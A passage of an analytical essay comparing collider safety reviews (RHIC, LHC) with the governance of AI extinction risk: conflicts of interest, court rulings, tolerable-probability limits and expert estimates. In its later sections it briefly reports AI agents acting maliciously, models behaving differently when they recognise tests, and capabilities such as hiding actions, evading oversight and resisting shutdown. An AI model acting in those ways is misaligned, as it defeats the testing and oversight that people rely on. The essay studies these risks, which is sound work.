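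A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited and partly because of experience with earlier models. By November 2026, those limits looked less secure in at least one area, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

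METR's agreement in October also adds less support than a second opinion normally would. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If that document omitted a danger or misdescribed a test, both assessments could be wrong for the same reason. The November review used extensive further data from the company, so it is a better check, but it covered a different part of the report.

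METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. It also revised an earlier judgment about known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap when it made that judgment.

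That is argument failure in an AI safety case, and it occurred in an incident far smaller than a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents of the same kind. The collider physicists could not do this because no one has ever observed a small strangelet accident, but AI developers can. If a company predicts how often its filters will fail and how long each failure will go unnoticed, outsiders can check those predictions against the actual failures before anyone relies on the filters to prevent something worse.

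## Who wrote the reviews and who decided to proceed

At both colliders, the laboratory that built the machine also chose the people who judged whether it was safe to switch on. No outside agency licensed accelerators on behalf of everyone else exposed to the risk. The US Department of Energy, which authorised RHIC, had also funded it.

### The panels and their ties to the laboratories

| Review | Who appointed the panel | Members | Members employed by the laboratory |
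|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | 4 | 0 |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN's director-general | 6 | 1 |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN's management | 5 | 4 |

None of the RHIC reviewers worked for Brookhaven, but some had a stake in the collider. Johnson, citing Posner, counts three of the four as experimenters who planned to use RHIC and later did. That is probably one too many, since two of the four reviewers, Jaffe and Wilczek, are theorists. But Wit Busza of MIT led one of RHIC's four original experiments.

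Dar and colleagues, who derived the supernova bound, were theorists at CERN. CERN planned to collide heavy nuclei at the LHC, so a finding against RHIC would have threatened CERN's own programme. Even so, they reported that the LHC's safety margin was far smaller than RHIC's.

CERN called its 2003 panel independent, although one of the six members worked there. It never called the 2008 panel independent. The title page of the review by Ellis and colleagues lists four authors in CERN's Theory Division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Johnson counts all five as CERN physicists because the first version of the review gave Tkachev a CERN affiliation. The authors removed that affiliation in September 2008.

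Giddings and Mangano wrote the black hole paper that the 2008 panel relied on, and Mangano also sat on the panel. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but in 2006 CERN had approved him for a visiting position, which he took up in 2009. He had also written one of the 2001 papers that first predicted black holes at the LHC, and he said he wanted to answer the questions it had raised.

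### Who checked the 2008 review

Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to the panel before showing it to the public or to other physicists. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee received the paper and the panel's review in May 2008. The committee advises the laboratory's governing council, and CERN describes it as a group of external scientists. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, wrote a favourable report, and CERN then published the panel's review.

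The wording became stronger at each stage, although the evidence on black holes stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance whatsoever". The panel wrote in its review of "no conceivable danger", and the committee wrote of "proof" that excluded any possibility of danger.

Other physicists then endorsed the review, including the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division and the UK's Institute of Physics. A group in Frankfurt published further arguments that the LHC was safe, saying they wanted to calm public alarm. These people did not work for CERN, but most belonged to a field that depends on it. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists come to the laboratory for their research.

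### RHIC's authorisation

Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the 1999 report. In May 2000 the reviewers withdrew the report's reassurances about the risk bounds. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get a new authorisation or to tell the press about the revised case, and he thought the laboratory should have done both.

Officials had approved RHIC when both theory and observation were supposed to have shown that it was safe. After the revision, the safety case depended on theory, and nobody asked the officials whether that was enough. If they trusted the theory, they would probably have approved the machine again, since the reviewers still considered it safe.

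Kent proposed three changes for future experiments:

1. People should agree on the tolerable probability of catastrophe beforehand.
2. Researchers should study whether an experiment can meet that limit well before it is due to start.
3. The debate should include experts who have no stake in the experiment.

CERN knew of these ideas years before the LHC started. Kent did part of the work with CERN's financial support, and his acknowledgements thank John Ellis, later a member of the 2008 panel, for suggesting relevant questions. (By the strictest standard of independence, the laboratories' best-known critic also had a conflict of interest.)

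CERN did not adopt a tolerable probability. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the New Yorker that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a later work by Johnson, a colleague at a CERN talk in August 2008 praised Ellis for "very wisely" avoiding the word "probability", and Ellis agreed. When the astronomer Martin Rees said the risk was no more than one in 50 million, Ellis obtained a statement from Rees that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

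Ellis had some reason to object, because one in 50 million is the supernova bound for RHIC, and many people would have read it as an estimate for the LHC. However, CERN could have said how much risk it would accept without publishing an estimate, and it avoided the subject altogether.

The safety work also came late. CERN released the final review less than three months before start-up, after spending billions of dollars on the LHC. Johnson quotes a 1989 opinion in which Judge Stephen Breyer argued that environmental reviews should come early because of the human "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built." Physicists also remembered the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it. A finding of danger in 2008 could have led to the LHC's cancellation too.

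### The case for leaving it to specialists

The laboratories had good reason to rely on particle physicists, because hardly anyone else could follow the argument. Ellis doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields would understand Giddings and Mangano's paper, so the panel wrote a simpler account for those readers. Brian Cox, a physicist and broadcaster, said that at some point it is worth accepting the views of experts.

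Critics from outside the field could also make mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Otto Rössler calculated that a black hole produced by the LHC might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN asked Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to examine the argument, and he judged it invalid and internally inconsistent.

But expertise in physics does not settle how much risk other people should bear, and some of the mistakes in the RHIC papers were not about physics. Kent found that the authors had misunderstood what their own probabilities implied, an error any statistician could have pointed out. He complained that theoretical physicists and administrators had set the criteria for going ahead without professional risk analysts or representatives of the wider public.

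Defenders of the LHC also argued that physicists would not risk their own lives and their children's. Johnson answers that physicists might accept a higher risk than other people would because they value the results more, even though nobody suspects them of wanting to destroy the Earth. As evidence, he notes that the RHIC reviewers had called a one in 5,000 risk comfortable.

That evidence is weak. The right figure is about one in 10,000, as Kent acknowledged in 2015 after Johnson queried it. If the reviewers had made an arithmetic mistake, as Kent suspected, we can infer little from the remark about how much risk they would knowingly have accepted.

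### What the courts did

American courts can stop an activity because of a small chance that it will kill people. Johnson found a precedent in a 1946 case about a coal mine in Kentucky, where a railway company feared that digging would bring a mountainside down on its track. The trial judge refused to intervene because a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed the decision and said that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

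The American courts never considered how likely the LHC was to cause a catastrophe. Wagner and Sancho sued under a law that requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed their suit in September 2008 because American funding and participation did not give the federal government a large enough role in the European project for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the law would have required only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

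The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in August 2010. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue, and that the US government did not control the LHC.

In Germany, a plaintiff asked the courts to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that she had to explain coherently how the experiments might cause the disaster she feared, however large it was.

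The German ruling puts the burden of proof on the objector. That prevents people from stopping an experiment merely by imagining a terrible outcome. But it also favours the laboratory when the science is so difficult that few outsiders could meet that burden and most of those who could are working in the field.

Suing CERN directly was even harder because treaties give it immunity in Switzerland and France. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 for that reason. Johnson argues that an Illinois court could have claimed jurisdiction, because Fermilab, near Chicago, processes a large share of the LHC's data.

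### Johnson's test for the experts

If a court did consider whether a collider was dangerous, the judge would have to choose between experts whose arguments almost no judge could follow. American judges normally screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether the theory behind it can be tested, but in this case the decisive test would be to run the collider.

Johnson therefore proposes that judges assess the people and institutions behind the safety claim. Courts have long experience of deciding whether a witness is biased or an organisation careless. He suggests four questions, which he applies mainly to the LHC. His account of RHIC supports similar answers.

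| What the judge would ask | RHIC | LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Could the underlying theory be wrong? | The assurance that no foreseeable collider could make black holes lasted two years | Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject" |
| Could the work contain mistakes? | Kent found errors in both of the main safety papers | The proof depends on eight white dwarfs, and the data on five of them come from one 2007 paper |
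| Could group pressure have hidden doubts? | The physicist Francesco Calogero found most colleagues more concerned with publicity than with objectivity | Ellis called critics "nuts" |
| Did the assessors stand to gain? | Some planned to use the collider | CERN employed most of the panel |

Some of the answers are more damaging than others. The argument requires only one white dwarf with the right properties, so if the 2007 paper were wrong, the other three could still support it. Johnson also treats Hawking radiation as an argument that CERN had abandoned by 2008, but Ellis and colleagues still included it in their case. Johnson cites a talk by Ellis as a sign of pressure on dissenters. Ellis asked who in the audience believed the black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. He was joking and laughing, so the remark is poor evidence of intimidation.

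In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson adds that a judge could check experts' consistency by comparing what they say about their own experiment with what they say about risks elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent" and thought it reasonable to trust the experts. But when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that even unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough harm. She acknowledged the tension and said she did not know how to resolve it.

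A more basic limitation is that the test helps a judge to decide how likely the safety argument is to be wrong, which is P(¬A) in Ord and colleagues' formula, but not how likely a catastrophe would be if it were wrong. Both colliders do badly on the test, although nobody has found a good reason to think that either was dangerous. Any large experiment whose builders are also the leading experts would probably do badly too.

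Johnson thought the odds of disaster "quite slim" and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. He wanted a judge to decide after questioning witnesses and obtaining internal documents. A poor result on his test seems a better reason to order an independent review and delay the experiment until it is finished than to ban the experiment.

### AI companies set their own limits

Johnson compares CERN to a drug company that takes a product to market on the word of five of its own employees, which would cause a scandal. Drug companies run most of their own trials, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. AI developers mostly test their own models, write the safety case and decide for themselves whether to release the model. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence.

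Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety advisers makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework's aim is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm would be low enough.

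In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had defined a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated limit on how likely a given level of harm may be. They also generally did not say at what level of capability they would pause development.

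The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly meets Kent's proposals. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each major type of risk, they must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

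However, the code does not name a tolerable probability of catastrophe or require companies to express their tiers as probabilities. Each company proposes its own limits and judges whether it has met them. Two companies could therefore accept very different chances of the same disaster and both follow the code, as long as each could justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

The code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if it can show that the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early enough and could not find any. The second exception could matter because, as in particle physics, many of the people with the right skills work for the organisations they would have to assess. Even when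 outsiders test a model, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

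## How far an AI system resembles a collider

The collider standards are relevant to AI only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben begins with the fear that the LHC would make a black hole, asks how probable the destruction of humanity must be to outweigh an activity's benefits, and then turns directly to AI. Other writers think AI is more like electricity or the arrival of a new species.

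### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that people group with a new case to forecast it or set a standard for it. But every case belongs to many classes, and each suggests a different answer. No country had left the euro before 2015, so a forecaster who wanted to know whether Greece would leave could have looked at failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

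Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer. They cannot solve it for a single case such as the arrival of superhuman AI.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many reference classes to find a starting probability that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. The table gives the weighted averages for five of them.

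| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Other species that died out, such as large animals after humans arrived | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have seemed able to cause extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
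| Other alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons and others | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. A collider could reasonably be classed as either "threatening inventions" or "other alleged extinction threats", whose averages differ by a factor of about 700.

The answer also depends on how people count the cases within a class. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a formula that gives the next one a 1/(2*n* + 2) chance of doing so, where *n* is the number of past inventions counted. Grouping past inventions into nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting about 80 of them separately gives 0.6%. With no history, the formula gives 50%, so much of the 5% comes from this starting assumption. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these figures as upper bounds.

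Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a high or low figure depends on. People who expect the worst from AI, for example, rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

### A forecast or a standard

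Some people use the collider cases to forecast that AI probably won't destroy the world, because physicists' machines didn't. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) makes a broader argument of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, based on a century of failed prophecies. In 1979, for instance, the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war.

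This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom. It is weaker evidence against someone who puts the chance at 10%, because even if every such warning were accurate, we should expect no catastrophe in nine out of ten cases.

Scientists have also rarely asked whether their own research might end the world. AI Impacts found only four cases besides AI: the atomic bomb, genetic engineering in the 1970s, RHIC, and sending messages to possible extraterrestrials. Four cases without a disaster cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, even a 50% chance of disaster in each, and the selection effect weakens this evidence further.

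The deeper problem with the comparison is that the collider fears were probably unfounded for a reason that has no bearing on how an AI system will behave. If the theory is right, dangerous strangelets do not exist.

The other use is to set a standard for how much proof of safety people should demand when everyone's life is at stake. This does not require AI to be as safe or as dangerous as a collider. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt in both fraud and murder trials because a wrongful conviction is a grave harm, whether or not the defendants in each are equally likely to be guilty. Similarly, Kent wanted a very low risk limit for RHIC because an accident would have killed everyone, and that reason applies to any activity with the same worst outcome.

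What the laboratories did, though, is a weaker precedent than Kent's argument. Neither adopted a tolerable probability. Before switching on its collider, each published a case against every accident that people had described. This required little sacrifice, because much of the evidence came from nature and neither laboratory had to give up its machine. We cannot infer that the same governments would have insisted on proof if it had meant abandoning the project.

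### Feature by feature

In the table, a stricter standard means either a lower tolerable probability or stronger proof that the risk is below it.

| Feature | Colliders | AI | What the difference argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural experiments | Billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions | None | A different procedure |
| Theory | Well tested, though incomplete | No theory that reliably predicts how a trained system will behave | A stricter standard |
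| Opinion among specialists | At or near zero risk | Anything from zero to near certainty | A stricter standard |
| Start | A date | One model after another | A different procedure |
| Response to testing | None | A model may behave differently if it recognises a test | A stricter standard |
| Effect of one refusal | Ends the risk from that machine | Other developers may carry on | A looser standard, but only for a developer acting alone |

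AI's larger claimed benefits also argue for a looser standard, for people who accept that benefits can justify a risk of extinction.

**Natural experiments.** In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that extinction risks can't be calculated, but name asteroids as an exception. Astronomers can use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Colliders resemble asteroids because both are physical systems with a long natural record, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance.

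The nearest thing to a natural experiment with AI is the spread of humans, which was bad for many other species. However, humans were not trained to benefit other species, whereas developers choose what to train an AI system for, even if they do not always get it. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution but not a basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe. The lack of a natural record does not justify accepting more risk, and it means that developers must produce the evidence themselves, starting with systems too weak to do much harm.

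*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Each estimate is one person's judgment about matters such as how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Physicists' assurance that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole lasted only two years, but they knew exactly which assumption had changed and could repeat the calculation without it. AI developers seldom have such a calculation, so their safety arguments are more likely to fail for reasons nobody has thought of. This is a reason to demand wider margins and several independent lines of evidence.

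**Opinion among specialists.** In 2010, John Ellis of CERN was still giving talks on why the LHC had never been likely to destroy the planet (Dacey, 2010, *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*). Specialists have no comparable agreement about AI. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), and individual answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

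Kent and Johnson worried that physicists would understate the danger because they wanted their results. AI company employees also have reasons to want their work to continue, so their warnings seem to go against their own interest. But Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that predictions of doom reinforce this myth. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a more innocent bias, in which people who already believe AI will change the world are the ones who become AI researchers.

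There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Knowledge may cause concern, or concerned people may be more likely to read about safety. None of these biases would turn the disagreement into a consensus that the risk is negligible. Germany's constitutional court told an objector to the LHC that a general distrust of physics was not enough, but the doubts about AI come from within the field. It is fair to expect developers to answer them.

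Reviewers could finish assessing RHIC before its start date. AI capabilities, however, build up over many models, so no single launch is obviously the one that needs the review. Developers therefore need to repeat the assessment and keep the total risk across all releases below a limit. Building up gradually also lets them stop between steps, which is why Plaga wanted CERN to raise the LHC's energy in stages.

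Genetic engineering may be a better model for the procedure. In 1974 a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Like AI researchers, the biologists lacked the theory to calculate the danger. Berg later recalled that the committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". Scientists observed the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Regulators relaxed many of the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. AI Impacts quotes Berg's view in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious. But the biologists were not competing for a market worth trillions of dollars, as AI developers are today.

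If the US government had refused to switch on RHIC, the risk from RHIC would have been zero. (CERN would still have collided lead nuclei at higher energies, but a few governments pay for all such machines and could have stopped them.) When an AI company stops, its competitors continue. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 10% if the company continues and 9.5% if it stops. Its decision then changes the risk by only half a percentage point. The company might even claim that a careful developer lowers the total risk by continuing.

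A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out how hard it is to calculate how much an intervention reduces the risk from AI. With an asteroid, we can compare trying to deflect it with doing nothing. But the companies that create AI risk also work on making their systems controllable, because customers want that, so there is no clear "do nothing" case for AI.

The argument that other developers would carry on anyway does not make one company's contribution small, because even half a percentage point of extinction risk is 40 million expected deaths among eight billion people. The argument also fails for governments acting together. If every developer relies on it, nobody stops, although a joint refusal would remove most of the risk. The standard should therefore apply to the whole race, and the procedure has to include some agreement between the competitors.

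### Small failures as warnings

No collider ever came close to a strangelet accident, so physicists had no smaller failures to learn from. AI systems have already had such failures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have recently acted "autonomously and maliciously".

In a documented case from 2026, Anthropic revised its judgment about chemical and biological weapons because it had made that judgment without noticing an eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous requests. The failure of a safeguard thus exposed a mistake in a safety claim without coming close to a catastrophe.

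Such incidents do not show that current models could cause a catastrophe. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. They would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

That list plays a similar role to the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet, but the conditions for AI can change. Whether strange matter can be stable is fixed by the laws of physics, while companies are deliberately improving AI's ability to plan and giving it access to more systems.

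Warning evidence of this kind makes a different procedure possible. Developers and regulators can decide in advance which incidents should halt a project.

But if newer AI models misbehave less often in tests, they may have improved, or they may have recognised the tests. A gold nucleus collides in the same way whether or not a detector is running. Fewer incidents in tests are therefore reassuring only if researchers can show that the models behave the same way elsewhere, which calls for a stricter standard of proof.

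### The case against the comparison

Crease (2016), the historian of the early RHIC controversy, argues in *Unknown unknowns* that people do science a disservice when they use dangers they cannot describe as a reason to close colliders. Several critics think AI extinction is nearly as vague a danger.

The RHIC reviewers could specify the charge and lifetime of the strangelets they were excluding. Benthall (2026), in *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for the same precision about AI. Risk analysts often estimate risk by multiplying the hazard, the exposure to it, and the vulnerability of whatever is exposed. Benthall finds all three unclear for AI. "AI" covers many technologies, and nobody has explained which outcomes are "similarly bad" to extinction. In some scenarios the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, so virologists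 or weapons experts would have to judge whether it is feasible. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually make it without AI, and better public health institutions would help whether or not AI was involved.

A Lawfare review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

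Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters cannot prove their skill at judging such risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, would need about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better.

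If nobody can calculate the risk, no developer can show that it is below one in a million, let alone Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. Applying the collider standard would then amount to a ban, decided by the choice of analogy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. Society dealt with electrocutions and fires as they occurred, and never required the builders of power stations to prove that electricity could not cause human extinction. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk about the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harms that AI already causes.

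This is a strong case against borrowing the colliders' numbers, but a weaker one against borrowing the demand for proof. Kent described the collider disasters, too, as speculation about hypothetical phenomena for which there was no evidence. The strangelet fear reached the public as a passing remark, and physicists spent months turning it into a list of testable conditions. Similar work on AI has begun. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points to a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone. Gowers remains undecided about the risk, but says that his early objections, such as that an AI has no wants, already had well-known answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even without a precise probability, researchers can ask which assumptions matter and what evidence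 would change the assessment.

Vagueness also weakens claims of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. In that case, governments should prefer policies that would also help if the risk turned out to be high.

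The remaining disagreement is about who must prove what. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Kent argues that bystanders should not have to bear a risk of death that someone else has chosen for them. Both principles are sound, and they conflict only when an activity might plausibly kill people who never agreed to it. Early electricity posed no such threat to the whole species. Many of the people who know AI best think it does pose one, and they have described how it might arise in more detail than anyone could describe a deadly strangelet in the summer of 1999.

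## The extinction probability that the precedents would allow for AI

The collider precedent gives no single number for AI, because the number depends on whether the precedent is taken to be what the evidence about RHIC established, what the reviewers asserted or what their critics demanded.

When RHIC started, the weakest lunar bound on the risk of catastrophe was 10⁻⁵ over ten years, or one in a million a year, and the US government let the machine run. That bound was the largest risk the evidence couldn't rule out, and nobody at Brookhaven agreed to run a risk of that size. The decision therefore doesn't show that a yearly extinction risk of one in a million is tolerable. On the strictest assumptions the Moon gave no bound at all, so the same reasoning would make even a certain catastrophe tolerable.

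The reviewers claimed much more than the bounds could show. Jaffe and colleagues judged it "extremely unlikely" that RHIC would make a strangelet, and Ellis and colleagues found no basis for any conceivable threat at the LHC. Applied to AI, this standard would require developers to show that there is no credible route to catastrophe. It doesn't specify a probability, and today's AI developers could not meet it, since some of their own senior researchers think such a route exists. Some physicists thought verbal assurances were not enough even for RHIC. Kent quotes Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who wrote in 1999 that repeating the word "unlikely" any number of times would not calm fears of a total disaster.

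Only the critics proposed limits. Kent ended his paper by extending his argument beyond colliders to dangers he considered undoubtedly real, such as climate change.

### The standards in one table

The table assumes a population of eight billion and spreads any figure for a whole programme evenly over ten years. Compton's limit of three in a million applied to a single bomb test, so the table treats it as the total risk allowed over a decade. If the same risk were acceptable every year, the annual limit would be ten times higher.

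| Figure | Type | Yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, counting future lives | Limit | 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ (present lives only) |
| Kent, present lives only | Limit | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| UK limit for accidents killing 50, extended to everyone | Limit | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Strongest lunar bound for RHIC | Bound | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.016 |
| One expected death in ten years | Limit | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
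| Asteroid test | Limit | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| Supernova bound for RHIC | Bound | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 16 |
| Middle lunar bound for RHIC | Bound | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,600 |
| Compton's three in a million | Limit | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,400 |
| Weakest lunar bound for RHIC | Bound | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| Individual radiation standard, applied to everyone | Limit | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| UK upper limit for a member of the public, applied to everyone | Limit | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |

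Population growth since Kent wrote hardly matters. His calculation now gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, and both round to 10⁻¹⁵.

The strictest and loosest limits differ by 18 orders of magnitude. Nine of these come from scaling the limit by the number of deaths, seven from counting future lives, and two from the choice between the UK's upper limit for individuals and the radiation standard. None of the 18 comes from physics, so better science could not narrow the range.

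### What AI researchers estimate

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

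The question had no deadline, and it covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the researchers asked about such outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 10% on one question and 5% on the other three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for the version with a 100-year limit.

Those answers are now three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This does not update the 2023 figures, because a person could favour that policy whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or at 50%.

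*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of a less extreme event, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert gave this a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The forecasts were roughly five times as high assuming rapid progress. The probability of extinction must be lower than these figures, because AI could kill more than 10% of people without killing everyone.

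Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes the September 2026 posts that brought the subject to a wide audience. Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", or by about 2030, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which means by 2036.

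The article's headline omits "more than", and its summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. He did write that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He considers the risk from existing models low.

Other well-known figures cover different events:

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
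| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| Expert forecasters | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if progress is slow | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | All humans killed | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
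| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Extinction | None given | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios reports the figures from Hinton and Amodei. Amodei's is the highest in the table but describes the vaguest event, so it does not show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger is. Some people give much higher figures. Gowers writes that in some circles it is not extreme to believe there is a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, which works out to nearly 7% a year.

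### Ten per cent against the limits

A 10% risk of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year. Among eight billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the approximately 62 million who now die each year from all causes.

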